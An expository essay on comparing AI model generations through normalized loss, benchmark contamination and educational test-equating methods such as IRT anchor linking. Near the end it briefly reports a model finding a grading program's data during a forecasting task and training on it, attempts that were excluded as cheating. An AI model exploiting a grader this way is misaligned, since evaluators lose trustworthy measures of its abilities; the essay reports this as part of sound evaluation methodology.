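One such domain can dominate an average, depending on how the tester computes it. The set of papers with LaTeX was one of seven domains in its source. If the other six each had a perplexity of 15, the equally weighted mean of the seven perplexities would be about 56,000. Averaging the seven losses, also with equal weights, and then converting the result to perplexity would give 64.

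More training can make a model worse on some domains. Between 20 billion and 150 billion training tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains. Adding parameters helped more consistently. When Magnusson and colleagues compared three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, the larger ones did better on every domain, though the most improved domain typically gained about twice as fast as the least improved.

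Within each domain, average loss also gives more weight to common tokens. About 5% of the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss of the 7-billion-parameter Pythia model, because those tokens occur so often. The 1-billion-parameter model was better than the larger one at predicting between 8.5% and 32.1% of the vocabulary, depending on the source, and these were mostly rarer tokens. They barely affect the average, even though a rare technical term may matter more to a user than a common word such as "the".

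### Overlap and cutoff dates

Holding some documents back is not enough to keep test text out of the training data, because web pages quote and copy one another. Magnusson and colleagues therefore removed every training document that contained a paragraph from their test text. They ignored paragraphs of fewer than about 13 words, which can match by chance. This removed 2.8% of the documents in the Pile and less than 1% in each of the other five collections.

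The method finds only exact matches, so it misses paraphrases and translations. It also does not work on code, because short lines recur in unrelated programs, so Magnusson and colleagues left code unfiltered. Above all, it requires access to the training data, which the developers of most leading models keep secret.

The usual substitute is to test models on text too new for them to have trained on. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used web pages, code and mathematics papers from June to October 2023, the latest they could get. But some of the models they tested, such as Jamba and StarCoder2, came out in 2024 and could have trained on text from those months.

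This problem is built into comparisons between generations, since a newer model usually has a later cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Suppose model A's data ends in December 2024 and model B's in December 2025:

| Test text written in | Could A have trained on it? | Could B have trained on it? | Advantage of B unrelated to general skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Yes | Yes | Uncertain, since either may have seen more copies |
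| 2025 | No | Yes | May remember the text, and knows the year's names and events |
| 2026 | No | No | Knows more recent names and events |

Text from 2025 is the worst choice, because only B's training data can include it. Removing exact copies from that data would not make the comparison fair, because B would still have been trained on other articles about the same elections, products and people, and so would assign their names a higher probability than A would. Text from 2026 is better, but B's training data ends a year closer to it than A's does.

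A tester can estimate this effect by scoring the same kind of text from each period. If B leads by 0.09 bits per byte on news from 2025 and by 0.05 on news from early 2026, exposure to text from 2025 probably accounts for much of the 0.04 difference. Part of the remaining 0.05 may also reflect fresher knowledge. Whether to count fresher knowledge as capability depends on the purpose of the comparison. It helps a user asking about recent events, but a tester measuring reasoning would want to exclude it.

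### Predicting one loss from another

If losses on different texts were unrelated, a tester would learn little from any one of them. In fact they are closely related, as long as the training data stays the same. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that a simple formula, a shifted power law, converts one loss to another:

$$L_1\approx K\,(L_0-E_0)^{\kappa}+E_1$$

The curve subtracts the floor $E_0$ from one loss, rescales the remainder and adds the other floor, $E_1$. Fitting it to pairs of losses gives the constants $K$ and $\kappa$.

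They first applied this to pairs of models with the same number of parameters and training tokens, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on code. Here $K$ was 0.63, $\kappa$ was 1.10, and the floors were 1.97 for FineWeb-Edu and 0.85 for code. A loss of 2.97 on FineWeb-Edu for the first model therefore corresponds to 1.48 on code for the second, and a loss of 2.47 corresponds to 1.14. The same increase in scale cuts the loss by 0.50 nats per token on FineWeb-Edu and by 0.34 on code, so equal drops in loss on different collections do not mean equal progress.

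The formula also worked for a single model tested on text unlike its training data, where $E_1$ is the lowest loss that a model with that training could reach on the new text. This could be well above the lowest loss for a model trained directly on the new text. For models trained on web pages with little or no code, each further improvement on web pages helped less on code.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues fitted the curves to 528 small models, and the curves remained accurate for six larger ones, each trained with about 20 times as much compute as the largest of the small ones. They also used only eight small models trained on a new collection of text to predict how well a large model trained on it would do. Their two methods were off by an average of 1.2% and 1.6% for the loss on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, and by 10.2% and 17.6% for the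 loss on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues then asked what moves a model from one curve to another. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training, they changed one factor at a time and compared the resulting curves:

| What they changed | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Training data | Large |
| Tokenizer (vocabularies of about 50,000 and 128,000), measured in bits per byte | Minor, with one exception |
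| Architecture (Llama, GPT or Mamba) | Limited |
| Model size, context length, optimizer settings | Negligible |

Even removing duplicate documents from the Pile shifted the curve slightly. By contrast, Mamba and Llama process text very differently, but when both were trained on the Pile, each had an average loss of 3.41 over the five collections, and their average losses on benchmark answers were 4.70 and 4.68. The exception for tokenizers was a group of existing models that clearly departed from the curve, but the real cause may be that these models used one set of parameters both to read tokens and to predict them.

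The small effect of tokenizers seems to conflict with the experiments in which bits per byte was only weakly linked to task scores across models with 85 different tokenizers. The most likely explanation is that the two studies covered different ranges of loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues included checkpoints from early in training, when losses are high, so a small shift caused by the tokenizer is hardly noticeable. The 85 models had all finished training on the same documents and their losses differed much less, so a shift of the same size could change their ranking, even though loss can still separate a weak model from a strong one.

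The result on training data is discouraging for comparisons across generations, because developers nearly always change the data, and doing so alters what a given loss implies about other text more than any other change does.

### From loss to ability

The strongest evidence that loss tracks ability comes from Huang and colleagues. They took 31 open models from different developers, with different tokenizers, designs and training data, and compared each model's bits per character on three kinds of text with its scores on 12 benchmarks. They paired web pages with tests of knowledge and common sense, code with programming tests, and mathematics papers with mathematics tests. To be fair to models with shorter context windows, they gave every model 1,900 tokens of context.

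Models with lower loss scored higher, and the relationship was almost linear. The correlation was about −0.95 within each of the three areas and −0.93 overall, where −1 would be a perfect line. The typical error of the overall line was 3.1 percentage points. Huang and colleagues left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had probably been trained on some of the benchmark questions.

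The straight-line relationship depends on the tester choosing text that suits the benchmark. The correlation was clearly weaker between mathematics scores and loss on general web pages, and between knowledge scores and loss on code. For MMLU, it was −0.89 with web pages and −0.93 with textbooks, which are closer to exam questions. When models solved GSM8K's word problems by writing programs, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted their scores better than loss on either alone. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the relationship holds for code, given its strict syntax and formally defined structures.

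In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) kept the data, tokenizer and architecture fixed. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, along with 28 smaller runs. On 12 benchmarks, models with equal loss had nearly equal scores, regardless of their size or how long they had trained.

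But on some benchmarks, performance improved only after the loss fell below a threshold. On MMLU, accuracy stayed at about 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token, and then rose steadily. GSM8K and two Chinese benchmarks had nearly the same threshold. Du and colleagues found the same pattern when they tracked the probability that each model gave to the correct choice, which can rise gradually. They checked this because some researchers had argued that such jumps are an artifact of scoring answers as simply right or wrong.

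A tester who looked only at models with losses above the threshold would see no sign that the ability was coming. The value of 2.2 is specific to these models, because a different tokenizer or mix of languages would change the loss at which the rise begins. The straight lines that Huang and colleagues found are consistent with such a threshold, because the researchers chose well-trained models that could already do the tasks.

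In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) argue against relying on loss. They reanalysed the results of an earlier study on 46 tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit or had no trend.

They also found that the choice of test text could reverse a conclusion about training data. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama scored better than models trained on C4 that had the same loss on C4 text. When the models were matched by loss on programming languages instead, the C4 models scored better. Benchmark details also mattered. The trend on CommonsenseQA was erratic in one set of experiments and clean in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other ways.

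The two papers disagree partly because they define success differently. Huang and colleagues mostly averaged scores across several benchmarks for a wide range of models, which smooths out the oddities of individual tasks. Lourie and colleagues applied a harder test by asking whether each task follows a curve that could be extrapolated. Some tasks may have failed that test because the models were too small or too similar to show a trend. For example, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no visible trend in a group of models with a narrow range of losses but did in a group with a wider range.

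The results from *Paloma* are less favourable to loss as a proxy for capability, although they come from only six models. Higher accuracy on HellaSwag went with lower perplexity on C4 (rank correlation −0.77) but higher perplexity on RedPajama (+0.94). Magnusson and colleagues warn against reading much into these numbers, because the models' task rankings changed considerably even between neighbouring checkpoints. Still, loss is a poor basis for ranking models of similar ability if its correlation with accuracy can change sign with the choice of text.

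*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews this mixed evidence and calls the part that holds up best "perplexity-capability correspondence", meaning that pretraining loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. The choice of tokenizer can also affect this correspondence. The SuperBPE model described earlier was trained on the same kind of data as the model it was compared with and matched it in bits per byte, but scored four points higher on tasks.

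Loss on the task itself is a better guide to accuracy than loss on general text. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that the relationship between general training loss and accuracy differed for each training collection. When they instead used loss on a benchmark's correct answers, models from all six collections fell roughly on one curve. The curve was hard to describe with a formula, because accuracy also depends on how much probability a model gives to the wrong answers. This measure also requires a benchmark with known answers, so it loses the main advantage of loss, which is that any fresh text can serve as a test.

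### Post-training, reasoning and tools

All of these experiments used base models, which have been through pretraining only. Most people use models that have also been through post-training, and loss on ordinary text means something different for these models. Huang and colleagues excluded them because they no longer predict arbitrary text but model structured exchanges of questions and responses. If developers reward a model for careful, polite answers, it may give less probability to the rambling style of a web forum, so that its loss on forum posts rises even as it becomes more useful.

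Huang and colleagues cited a common belief that models learn their abilities in pretraining and that later training changes little. That belief is harder to maintain now that developers use post-training to teach models to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on competition problems more than doubled as its reasoning budget grew, although its parameters stayed the same. Its loss on a fixed passage, measured without letting it reason, would have been the same each time, so a model can get very different scores at the same loss.

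Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote. A model solving a problem writes its own text, and can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. Its success depends on whether it recovers from its errors, which its loss on a finished proof does not measure. Tools further weaken the link between loss and capability, because a model that can run Python code may get an exact answer to a calculation whose result it would predict badly. An agent's success also depends on the software around it.

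To compute a model's loss on a text, a tester needs the probability the model gives to every token of that text. Many closed models are available only through services that do not provide this. Some return only the model's own writing, and others list a few of the most likely tokens at each step, which may not include the actual next token. Even when a company supplies full probabilities, they usually come from the post-trained model, and the company may change or withdraw the service. Magnusson and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, HELM, depended on calls to companies' services, so some of its measurements may not remain reproducible.

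### Where normalized loss is a sound comparison

Normalized loss works best inside a single research programme. A developer that trains several base models on the same data can use bits per byte to compare designs, sizes and training settings, and can expect large differences in loss to carry over to other text and many tasks. It can also track a model's progress during training, or test whether a new method reaches the same loss with less compute. Developers have the probabilities and training data that outsiders lack, so they can calculate loss and check directly whether the test text overlaps with the training data.

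When training data differs between generations, loss can still support the narrower claim that one base model predicts a particular kind of text better than another. Both models need to predict exactly the same bytes with comparable context, and the text should be newer than both models' training cutoffs. The sample also has to be large enough. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the link between loss and benchmark scores stopped getting stronger at around 3 million characters, while Magnusson and colleagues aimed for at least 100,000 tokens per domain.

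When one model has a lower loss in every domain, it has a lower average loss under any set of weights. The larger Pythia model had a lower loss than the smaller one in every domain tested. Neither the C4 model nor the Pile model had a lower loss in every domain, so it is most useful to report the two losses separately and let readers apply weights that fit their own purpose.

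## How educational testing joins different tests

When testers compare models by benchmark scores instead of loss, the older and newer models were often tested on different benchmarks. Examiners have long had the same problem with students. Two students who take the SAT, a US university admissions test, in different months answer different questions, and one set may be slightly harder. Admissions officers still treat a 600 from either month as the same result.

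*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) traces the problem of comparing scores across test versions back to the Army Alpha, an intelligence test the US Army used in the First World War. To prevent cheating, its designers made several versions, assigning questions to them at random. They checked how hard each version was and treated raw scores as interchangeable between versions that were about equally hard. Later testers converted the scores instead, so the versions no longer had to be equally hard.

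### Equating, weaker links and predictions

Linking means any conversion of scores from one test to another. Equating is the strict kind. It converts scores between versions of one test that follow the same blueprint, so that it should not matter which version a student took. Weaker links connect tests that differ in content or difficulty, such as the SAT and the ACT. Prediction aims instead to estimate, with the smallest possible error, what a student would score on a test they have not taken.

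The simplest link gives two tests the same mean and standard deviation. If test X has mean $\mu_X$ and standard deviation $\sigma_X$, and test Y has $\mu_Y$ and $\sigma_Y$, a score of $x$ converts to

$$y=\mu_Y+\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X)$$

The usual prediction formula also includes $\rho$, the correlation between the tests:

$$\hat{y}=\mu_Y+\rho\,\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X)$$

Suppose test X has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, test Y has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and their scores have a correlation of 0.8. A student who scores 70 on X is two standard deviations above average, so the link converts this to 700 on Y. The best prediction of the student's Y score is only 660, because a very high score usually partly reflects luck or skills that only X tests. The link converts 700 on Y back to 70 on X, but the best prediction of X from 660 on Y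 is 62.8.

A more flexible method, equipercentile linking, matches scores by rank. If 90% of students score below 64 on test X and 90% score below 610 on test Y, then 64 converts to 610.

These formulas produce an answer for any two tests, however unrelated. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, gives the example of linking a reading test to a mathematics test. The link is easy to calculate but reveals little about either skill. Moses describes one safeguard, a proposal by the psychometrician Neil Dorans to publish conversion tables only for tests that correlate at 0.866 or more. At that level, predicting a score on one test from a score on the other has half the typical error of guessing the average every time. At 0.8, the error falls by only 40%.

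Even a strong link can depend on who took the tests. In one set of conversion tables between the ACT and SAT, mathematics made up 25% of the total ACT score and 50% of the SAT total. Someone who is better at mathematics than at reading will therefore tend to do better on the SAT than the table implies. As a result, the best conversion differed between men and women, and between racial groups.

### Who takes which test

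To find out whether one test is harder than another, testers have to separate the difficulty of the tests from the ability of the people who took them. The main designs do this in different ways:

| Design | Who takes what | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single group | The same people take X and Y | Fatigue or practice can affect the second test |
| Random groups | Each person takes X or Y, chosen at random | Needs more people for the same precision |
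| Anchor items | Different groups take X and Y, which share some items | Relies on the shared items working the same way in both groups |

A tester can reduce the problem of fatigue in the single-group design by having half of the group take X first and the other half take Y first. AI models do not get tired, but testers rarely run every old model on every new benchmark, so comparisons between generations mostly depend on the third kind of overlap.

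Suppose last year's class averaged 70 on the old test and 12 on a set of anchor items, and this year's class averages 70 on the new test and 14 on the same anchor items. This year's class did better on the shared items but only equally well on its test, so the new test is probably harder. A linear link matches this year's average of 70 on the new test to its average of 14 on the anchor. If the standard deviation in each class is 10 on the test and 4 on the anchor, 14 is half a standard deviation above last year's anchor average. Half a standard deviation above last year's test average is 75, so a score of 70 on the new test is equivalent to 75 on the old one.

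That calculation chains two links through the anchor. Another approach uses the anchor to predict how this year's class would have done on the old test. With a correlation of 0.8 between anchor and test, the predicted average is 74, so 70 on the new test is worth 74 on the old one. Both approaches assume something about how each class would have done on the test it did not take. Moses reports that predicting through the anchor tends to be more accurate when the groups are similar, while chaining is less biased when they differ substantially.

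The usual advice is to choose anchor items that form a small version of the whole test, with at least 20 items or 20% of the test's items, and to put them in similar positions on both tests. Testers also check whether any anchor item has become unusually easy or hard for one group. A poor anchor can distort results. When the share of Florida third graders rated proficient in reading rose and then fell sharply, a review by Buros, a testing center, judged that the 2006 anchor items were the most likely cause.

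### A model of each answer

Item response theory (IRT) models the answer to each item instead of the total score. In the two-parameter version, the probability that a test taker answers an item correctly is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test taker's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is its slope. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73% on an item with a slope of 1 and 88% on an item with a slope of 2. In the simpler Rasch model, all items have the same slope. A three-parameter version adds a minimum probability, to allow for guessing on multiple-choice questions.

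A computer program estimates all these numbers together by searching for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the observed answers most probable. It can compare people who answered different items because getting half of the items right on a hard set indicates higher ability than getting half right on an easy set. The basic model assumes that all the items test one ability and that, among people of equal ability, those who get one item right are no more or less likely to get another right.

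If a student gets every question right, the model gives no finite best estimate of their ability, because a higher ability always makes those answers more probable. Programs can avoid this by assuming a typical distribution of abilities, but that pulls the estimate towards the average. The same problem arises when an AI model gets every item on a benchmark right.

A more general problem is that the answers do not determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. Multiply every ability and difficulty by a positive number $A$, add $B$ to each, and divide every slope by $A$. Then

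$$\frac{a}{A}\big((A\theta+B)-(Ab+B)\big)=a(\theta-b)$$

so every probability stays the same. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, with different zeros and different sizes of degree. Programs usually settle the matter by giving the group being tested an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a tester analyzes a class of 10-year-olds and a class of 15-year-olds separately, both classes get an average of 0, although the older children know far more.

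Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, point out that IRT analyses of AI models have the same ambiguity. These analyses also allow a mirror-image solution, in which the signs of all abilities, difficulties and slopes are reversed and the worst model appears to be the best. Requiring slopes to be positive or zero prevents this.

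### Joining two scales

As Stocking and Lord (1982), in *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory*, explain, two separate analyses give different estimates for the same item because each defines its own scale. Anchor items make it possible to convert one scale to the other. Suppose three anchor items got these difficulties:

| Anchor item | Old scale | New scale |
|---|---|---|
| First | −1 | −1.25 |
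| Second | 0 | −0.75 |
| Third | 1 | −0.25 |

If the model is right, one straight-line conversion, $\theta_{\text{old}}=A\,\theta_{\text{new}}+B$, should fit all three. The mean/sigma method finds it from the means and standard deviations of the difficulties:

$$A=\frac{\sigma(b_{\text{old}})}{\sigma(b_{\text{new}})}=\frac{0.816}{0.408}=2$$

$$B=\bar{b}_{\text{old}}-A\,\bar{b}_{\text{new}}=0-2\times(-0.75)=1.5$$

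An ability of 1 on the new scale is therefore $2\times1+1.5=3.5$ on the old one. If each analysis set its own group's mean to 0 and standard deviation to 1, the new group has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 on the old scale.

The anchors fit perfectly here, but real estimates contain errors, and their effect on the conversion grows outside the range the anchors cover. If the third item's difficulty on the new scale had come out as −0.15 instead of −0.25, $A$ would be 1.82 and $B$ would be 1.30. An ability of −0.75, near the middle of the anchors, would convert to −0.06 instead of 0. An ability of 1, well above all the anchors, would convert to 3.12 instead of 3.5, an error about six times as large. A conversion is most reliable when some anchor items are hard enough to challenge the new group and others are easy enough for the old one.

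The *plink* software (Weeks, 2010) offers mean/sigma and three alternatives. One of these, mean/mean, calculates $A$ by dividing the anchor items' average slope on the new scale by their average slope on the old one. The other two, Haebara and Stocking–Lord, use the items' characteristic curves, which show the probability of a correct answer at each ability. This helps because different combinations of difficulty and slope can give almost the same curve over the abilities that matter. Mean/sigma uses only the difficulties, so it can treat two nearly identical curves as quite different.

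Both curve methods try different values of $A$ and $B$ and compare the converted curves with the old ones at a range of abilities. Let $d_i(\theta)$ be the gap between the two curves for anchor item $i$. Haebara's method minimizes the squared gaps for each item, while Stocking and Lord's minimizes the squared gap in the expected total score:

$$\text{Haebara: }\sum_{\theta}\sum_i d_i(\theta)^2\qquad\text{Stocking–Lord: }\sum_{\theta}\Big(\sum_i d_i(\theta)\Big)^2$$

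Suppose that, at some ability, one item's probability of success is 10 percentage points higher on the converted curve and another's is 10 points lower. The two gaps cancel out in Stocking and Lord's method, because the expected total score is unchanged, while Haebara's method compares the curves item by item and counts both gaps.

Testers can also avoid converting scales by analyzing all the answers together, which is called concurrent calibration. They put both groups in one table, leave blanks for the items that people did not take, and estimate a single difficulty and slope for each anchor item. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a version of this method. Concurrent calibration can hide a bad anchor item because it forces the item to have the same difficulty in both groups, while separate analyses would show that the two estimates disagree.

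Tests can also be linked through shared test takers instead of shared items. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) analyzed benchmark items in separate batches because fitting them all together would have taken too much computation. Every AI model in the data had answered every item, so the researchers could use these shared models to join the batches with mean/sigma conversions.

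### What equating requires

Putting two tests on one scale does not make their scores interchangeable. Moses lists six requirements for equating, drawn from decades of work by Lord, Dorans and Holland, Kolen and Brennan, and others:

| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Same construct | The tests measure the same knowledge or skill |
| Same conditions | Instructions, timing, scoring and aids are the same |
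| Equal, high reliability | Both tests have equally small measurement errors |
| Equity | People of any given ability have no reason to prefer one test |
| Population invariance | The conversion is the same whichever group it comes from |
| Symmetry | Converting from X to Y and back returns the original score |

Predictions fail the symmetry requirement, so they can't serve as equating. Equating also requires equal reliability, for a less obvious reason. The National Research Council's *Uncommon Measures* (1999) explains it with the example of a weak student who can choose between two versions of a test. If the pass mark is 60 and the student's true level is 50, the student has about a 2% chance of passing a version with a typical error of 5 points, and a 16% chance if the typical error is 10 points. Weak students should therefore prefer the less reliable version, and strong students the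 more reliable one, even if both have the same average.

Lord showed in 1980 that tests with measurement error cannot satisfy equity exactly unless they are so alike that they need no equating. Moses therefore treats the requirements as goals and recommends making tests as reliable as possible so that they come close to meeting them.

Population invariance is easier to check, because testers can calculate a separate conversion for each group. Dorans and Holland proposed a measure of how much these conversions differ in 2000. If $e_g(x)$ is the conversion for group $g$, $e(x)$ is the conversion for everyone and $w_g$ is the group's share of the population, then

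$$\text{RMSD}(x)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\,(e_g(x)-e(x))^2}}{\sigma_Y}$$

Suppose a score converts to 590 for half the students, 610 for the other half and 600 overall, and the standard deviation is 100. The result is 0.1, so the group conversions are typically a tenth of a standard deviation from the overall one. Kolen and Brennan recommend comparing the groups directly as well, because the two halves differ by 20 points, twice the distance between either half and the overall conversion.

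A high correlation between two tests does not guarantee invariance, which means that the same conversion works for every group. Moses and Dorans compared the average scores of school districts on different tests in several US states. Within states, the averages correlated at 0.98 or more, but the best conversion between tests still varied from state to state. This can happen because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, and the line can differ between states.

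### Growth across school grades

Vertical scaling puts tests for different school grades on one scale to measure how much children learn. It is the closest parallel in human testing to comparing successive generations of AI models. The tests get harder as the students get better, so a fifth grader's score is not interchangeable with a third grader's, even on the same scale.

One way to put tests for different grades on the same scale is to give neighbouring grades some of the same questions, then link the tests from one grade to the next. The alternative is to give students a single scaling test that covers the material for all grades, along with their own grade's test. The two designs can give different results because they define growth differently. If children learn division in grades 3 and 4, a test with many division questions will show a lot of growth in those years and less in grades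 5 and 6. A scaling test spreads its questions over the whole subject, so division affects the result less.

Errors also accumulate over long chains. If each link has an independent random error of 0.05 units, 16 links have a combined error of about 0.2. If every link is off by 0.05 in the same direction, the total is 0.8. The SAT has had the same problem. Researchers found evidence that its scale drifted between 1963 and 1973. From 1994 to 2016, its makers linked each new version to four older ones to limit the effect of any single bad link.

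The method used to build a vertical scale can affect its results. On many scales built with IRT in the 1980s, scores became less spread out in later grades, which implied that weaker students were catching up. Scales built with other methods did not show this. Moses says nobody settled the cause, but suggested explanations include early estimation software, tests that measured more than one ability, and units that changed in size along the scale. Later IRT scales have generally not shown the shrinkage, but results still depend on technical choices. For example, three-parameter models produce more spread than Rasch models, and analyzing all grades together produces less spread than analyzing them separately.

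Linking the grades correctly still leaves the size of the intervals open. Take the IRT model and replace ability with $t=e^{\theta}$ and difficulty with $d=e^{b}$. The formula becomes

$$P=\frac{t^a}{t^a+d^a}$$

which gives every student exactly the same chance on every item as before. But growth can look very different:

| Scale | Typical student, grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | First gain | Second gain |
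|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| $t=e^{\theta}$ | 1.0 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

Learning slows down on the first scale and speeds up on the second, and no set of answers could show which is right.

Supporters of the Rasch model argue that it comes closest to a scale with equal intervals. Under that model, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same amount on every item, so items keep the same order of difficulty for everyone. The two-parameter model also lets items differ in slope, so the order can depend on ability. An item with difficulty 0 and slope 1 is easier than one with difficulty 0.5 and slope 2 for anyone with an ability below 1, and harder for anyone above it.

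Moses notes that the Rasch model often fits real answers less well, and that removing items that do not fit can narrow what the test measures. Even where the model fits, a scale in $t$ would describe the answers equally well. The model gives a good reason to call $\theta$ a convenient scale, but to claim that students learn faster in one grade than another, we need a reason from outside the test to treat the units of $\theta$ as equal.

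### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a US survey that tracks what students know over time. Its 1986 reading results suggested a large fall since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that 13-year-olds improved slightly over the same period, which made a general decline in teaching or reading habits an unlikely explanation. Rothman (1988) wrote in *Education Week* that this was apparently the first such anomaly in the survey's 18-year history, and that officials had delayed publication by at least four months.

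The survey had changed in several ways between the two tests, including the booklets that contained the questions. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) had described plans to change how the survey defined its age groups, to test all students in the spring instead of at three points in the school year, and to cover four subjects. *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design* (Rothman, 1988) reported that a panel of experts had concluded that changes in the test's design and administration produced the decline in scores. One member, the Harvard education professor Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the decline was real.

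*Education Week* (1990) reported that officials left comparisons with earlier years out of the published results and tested students again in 1988 to find out who was right. According to *Uncommon Measures*, the resulting studies found many very small effects, none large enough to explain the fall alone, that together made a substantial difference. A tester who tried each change separately might well have approved all of them. It is safer to give the complete old and new versions to random groups at the same time, because any difference in scores then comes from the versions and chance, not from a change in the students.

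### Linking tests that were never meant to match

In 1997, President Clinton proposed voluntary national tests in reading and mathematics. Some opponents suggested that linking the tests schools already used would make new ones unnecessary, and Congress asked the National Research Council whether this could work. The council's *Equivalency and Linkage of Educational Tests* (1998) concluded that it could not, because the existing tests differed in content, question types, difficulty, scoring, use and other respects. *Uncommon Measures* (1999) considered linking smaller sets of tests and reached only a slightly more optimistic conclusion.

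The committee based its answer partly on earlier attempts:

| Tests linked | Result |
|---|---|
| Eight commercial reading tests | Reasonably accurate, and similar for boys and girls, but not for racial groups |
| North Carolina's tests and NAEP | Good for the state as a whole, but needed adjustments of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for ethnic groups |
| Four states' tests and NAEP | The link varied between states by 0.18 to 0.6 standard deviations |
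| Four states' tests and NAEP, in 1990 and 1992 | About 0.3 standard deviations off for low scorers, with shifts of up to 0.15 in two years |
| Four states' mathematics tests and NAEP, in 1996 | The 95% confidence interval for one student's linked score spanned almost 2 standard deviations |

An interval of 2 standard deviations is so wide that it includes about two thirds of all students if scores follow a bell curve and the interval is centered on the average. The link for the eight reading tests was the most ambitious success. About 200,000 students took part in setting national norms, and 21 groups of about 5,000 each took two of the tests. But by the time the results came out, the tests had changed so much that the conversion tables were obsolete.

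Larger samples would not have solved the main problems. If students in one state learn more of what test A covers, a link based on them will be wrong for students in another state, however many take part. In another study, 8,239 applicants to the US military took both the military's entrance test and a NAEP test. By statistical measures, the link between the tests was accurate to about 0.02 standard deviations. But the applicants knew that the NAEP test had no consequences for them, so they may not have tried as hard on it, and the statistical checks could not detect this.

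Links can also go out of date when a test starts to matter. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores on the states' own tests rose somewhat more than scores on NAEP. The committee thought teachers had matched their lessons more closely to what the state tests covered, making those tests easier for each new class. An old conversion table would then overestimate how well the new students would do on NAEP. A link between two AI benchmarks can mislead in much the same way if developers start training for one of them.

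The report did not discourage linking for long, and Dorans (2020) wrote *Uncommon Measures Revisited* in response to the continuing spread of linking studies. *Most Measures are Still Uncommon* (2018) defends some of this work. It describes a common procedure for linking statewide tests in Australia and argues that, in a case from India, such a link would be better than none.

That argument is strongest when officials have to compare results anyway and would otherwise use raw scores. It is weaker when a link makes rough numbers look precise enough for decisions about individuals. The National Research Council's committee advised deciding first how accurate a link needs to be for its purpose. For comparing the averages of two school districts, it suggested a standard error below 0.05 standard deviations as a possible target. For deciding whether individual students had reached a fixed level,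 it suggested classifying at least 95% of them correctly as a possible target. North Carolina's link was accurate enough to compare group averages but not to classify individual students. Judging whether one AI model has passed a threshold is more like classifying a student, because there is no large group over which individual differences can average out.

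## When the same questions stop being the same test

Questions shared between an old test and a new one, called anchor items, can link the two tests only if they measure the same thing for both generations of test takers. Examiners can keep anchor items secret between sittings and assume that next year's students will resemble this year's. AI developers, however, train each new model on text that may include the anchor items and on the usual question formats, and they change the software it uses during the test. Any of these can make an anchor item easier for new models even if the ability it is supposed to measure has not improved.

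### One leaked question

In the one-parameter, or Rasch, model, joining two scales takes only a shift, the average difference between the anchors' difficulties:

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(b_{i,\text{old}}-b_{i,\text{new}}\big)$$

Suppose there are ten anchors, and the new generation of models is really one unit better than the old one. If each scale sets its own group's average ability to 0, nine of the anchors are rated one unit easier on the new scale. The tenth leaked into the new models' training data and is rated 4 units easier, 3 more than the others. The average difference is then $(9\times1+4)/10=1.3$ instead of 1, so every new model's linked ability is 0.3 too high, even for models that never saw the leaked question. A model with a true 50% chance on some item would appear to have a 57% chance.

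Developers can rarely measure a leak directly. Anthropic estimated one in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on the model's tests. The benchmark was BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Some of the answers had leaked online, so Anthropic asked the model the questions without letting it search or reason first. It got 24.0% right. In some long replies the model had deduced the answer, so Anthropic also looked only at short replies and got 15.1%, which it considers a better upper limit on memorization. Mythos Preview's best score on the benchmark was 86.9%, against 83.7% for Opus 4.6. That 3.2-point lead is much smaller than the possible leak, and memorization could explain all of it if Opus 4.6 had memorized fewer answers.

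Answers can also leak during the test. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data that the grading program used and trained its forecasting model on it. Anthropic checks all transcripts for this kind of cheating and excluded the affected attempts from the scores.

### Practising the type of question

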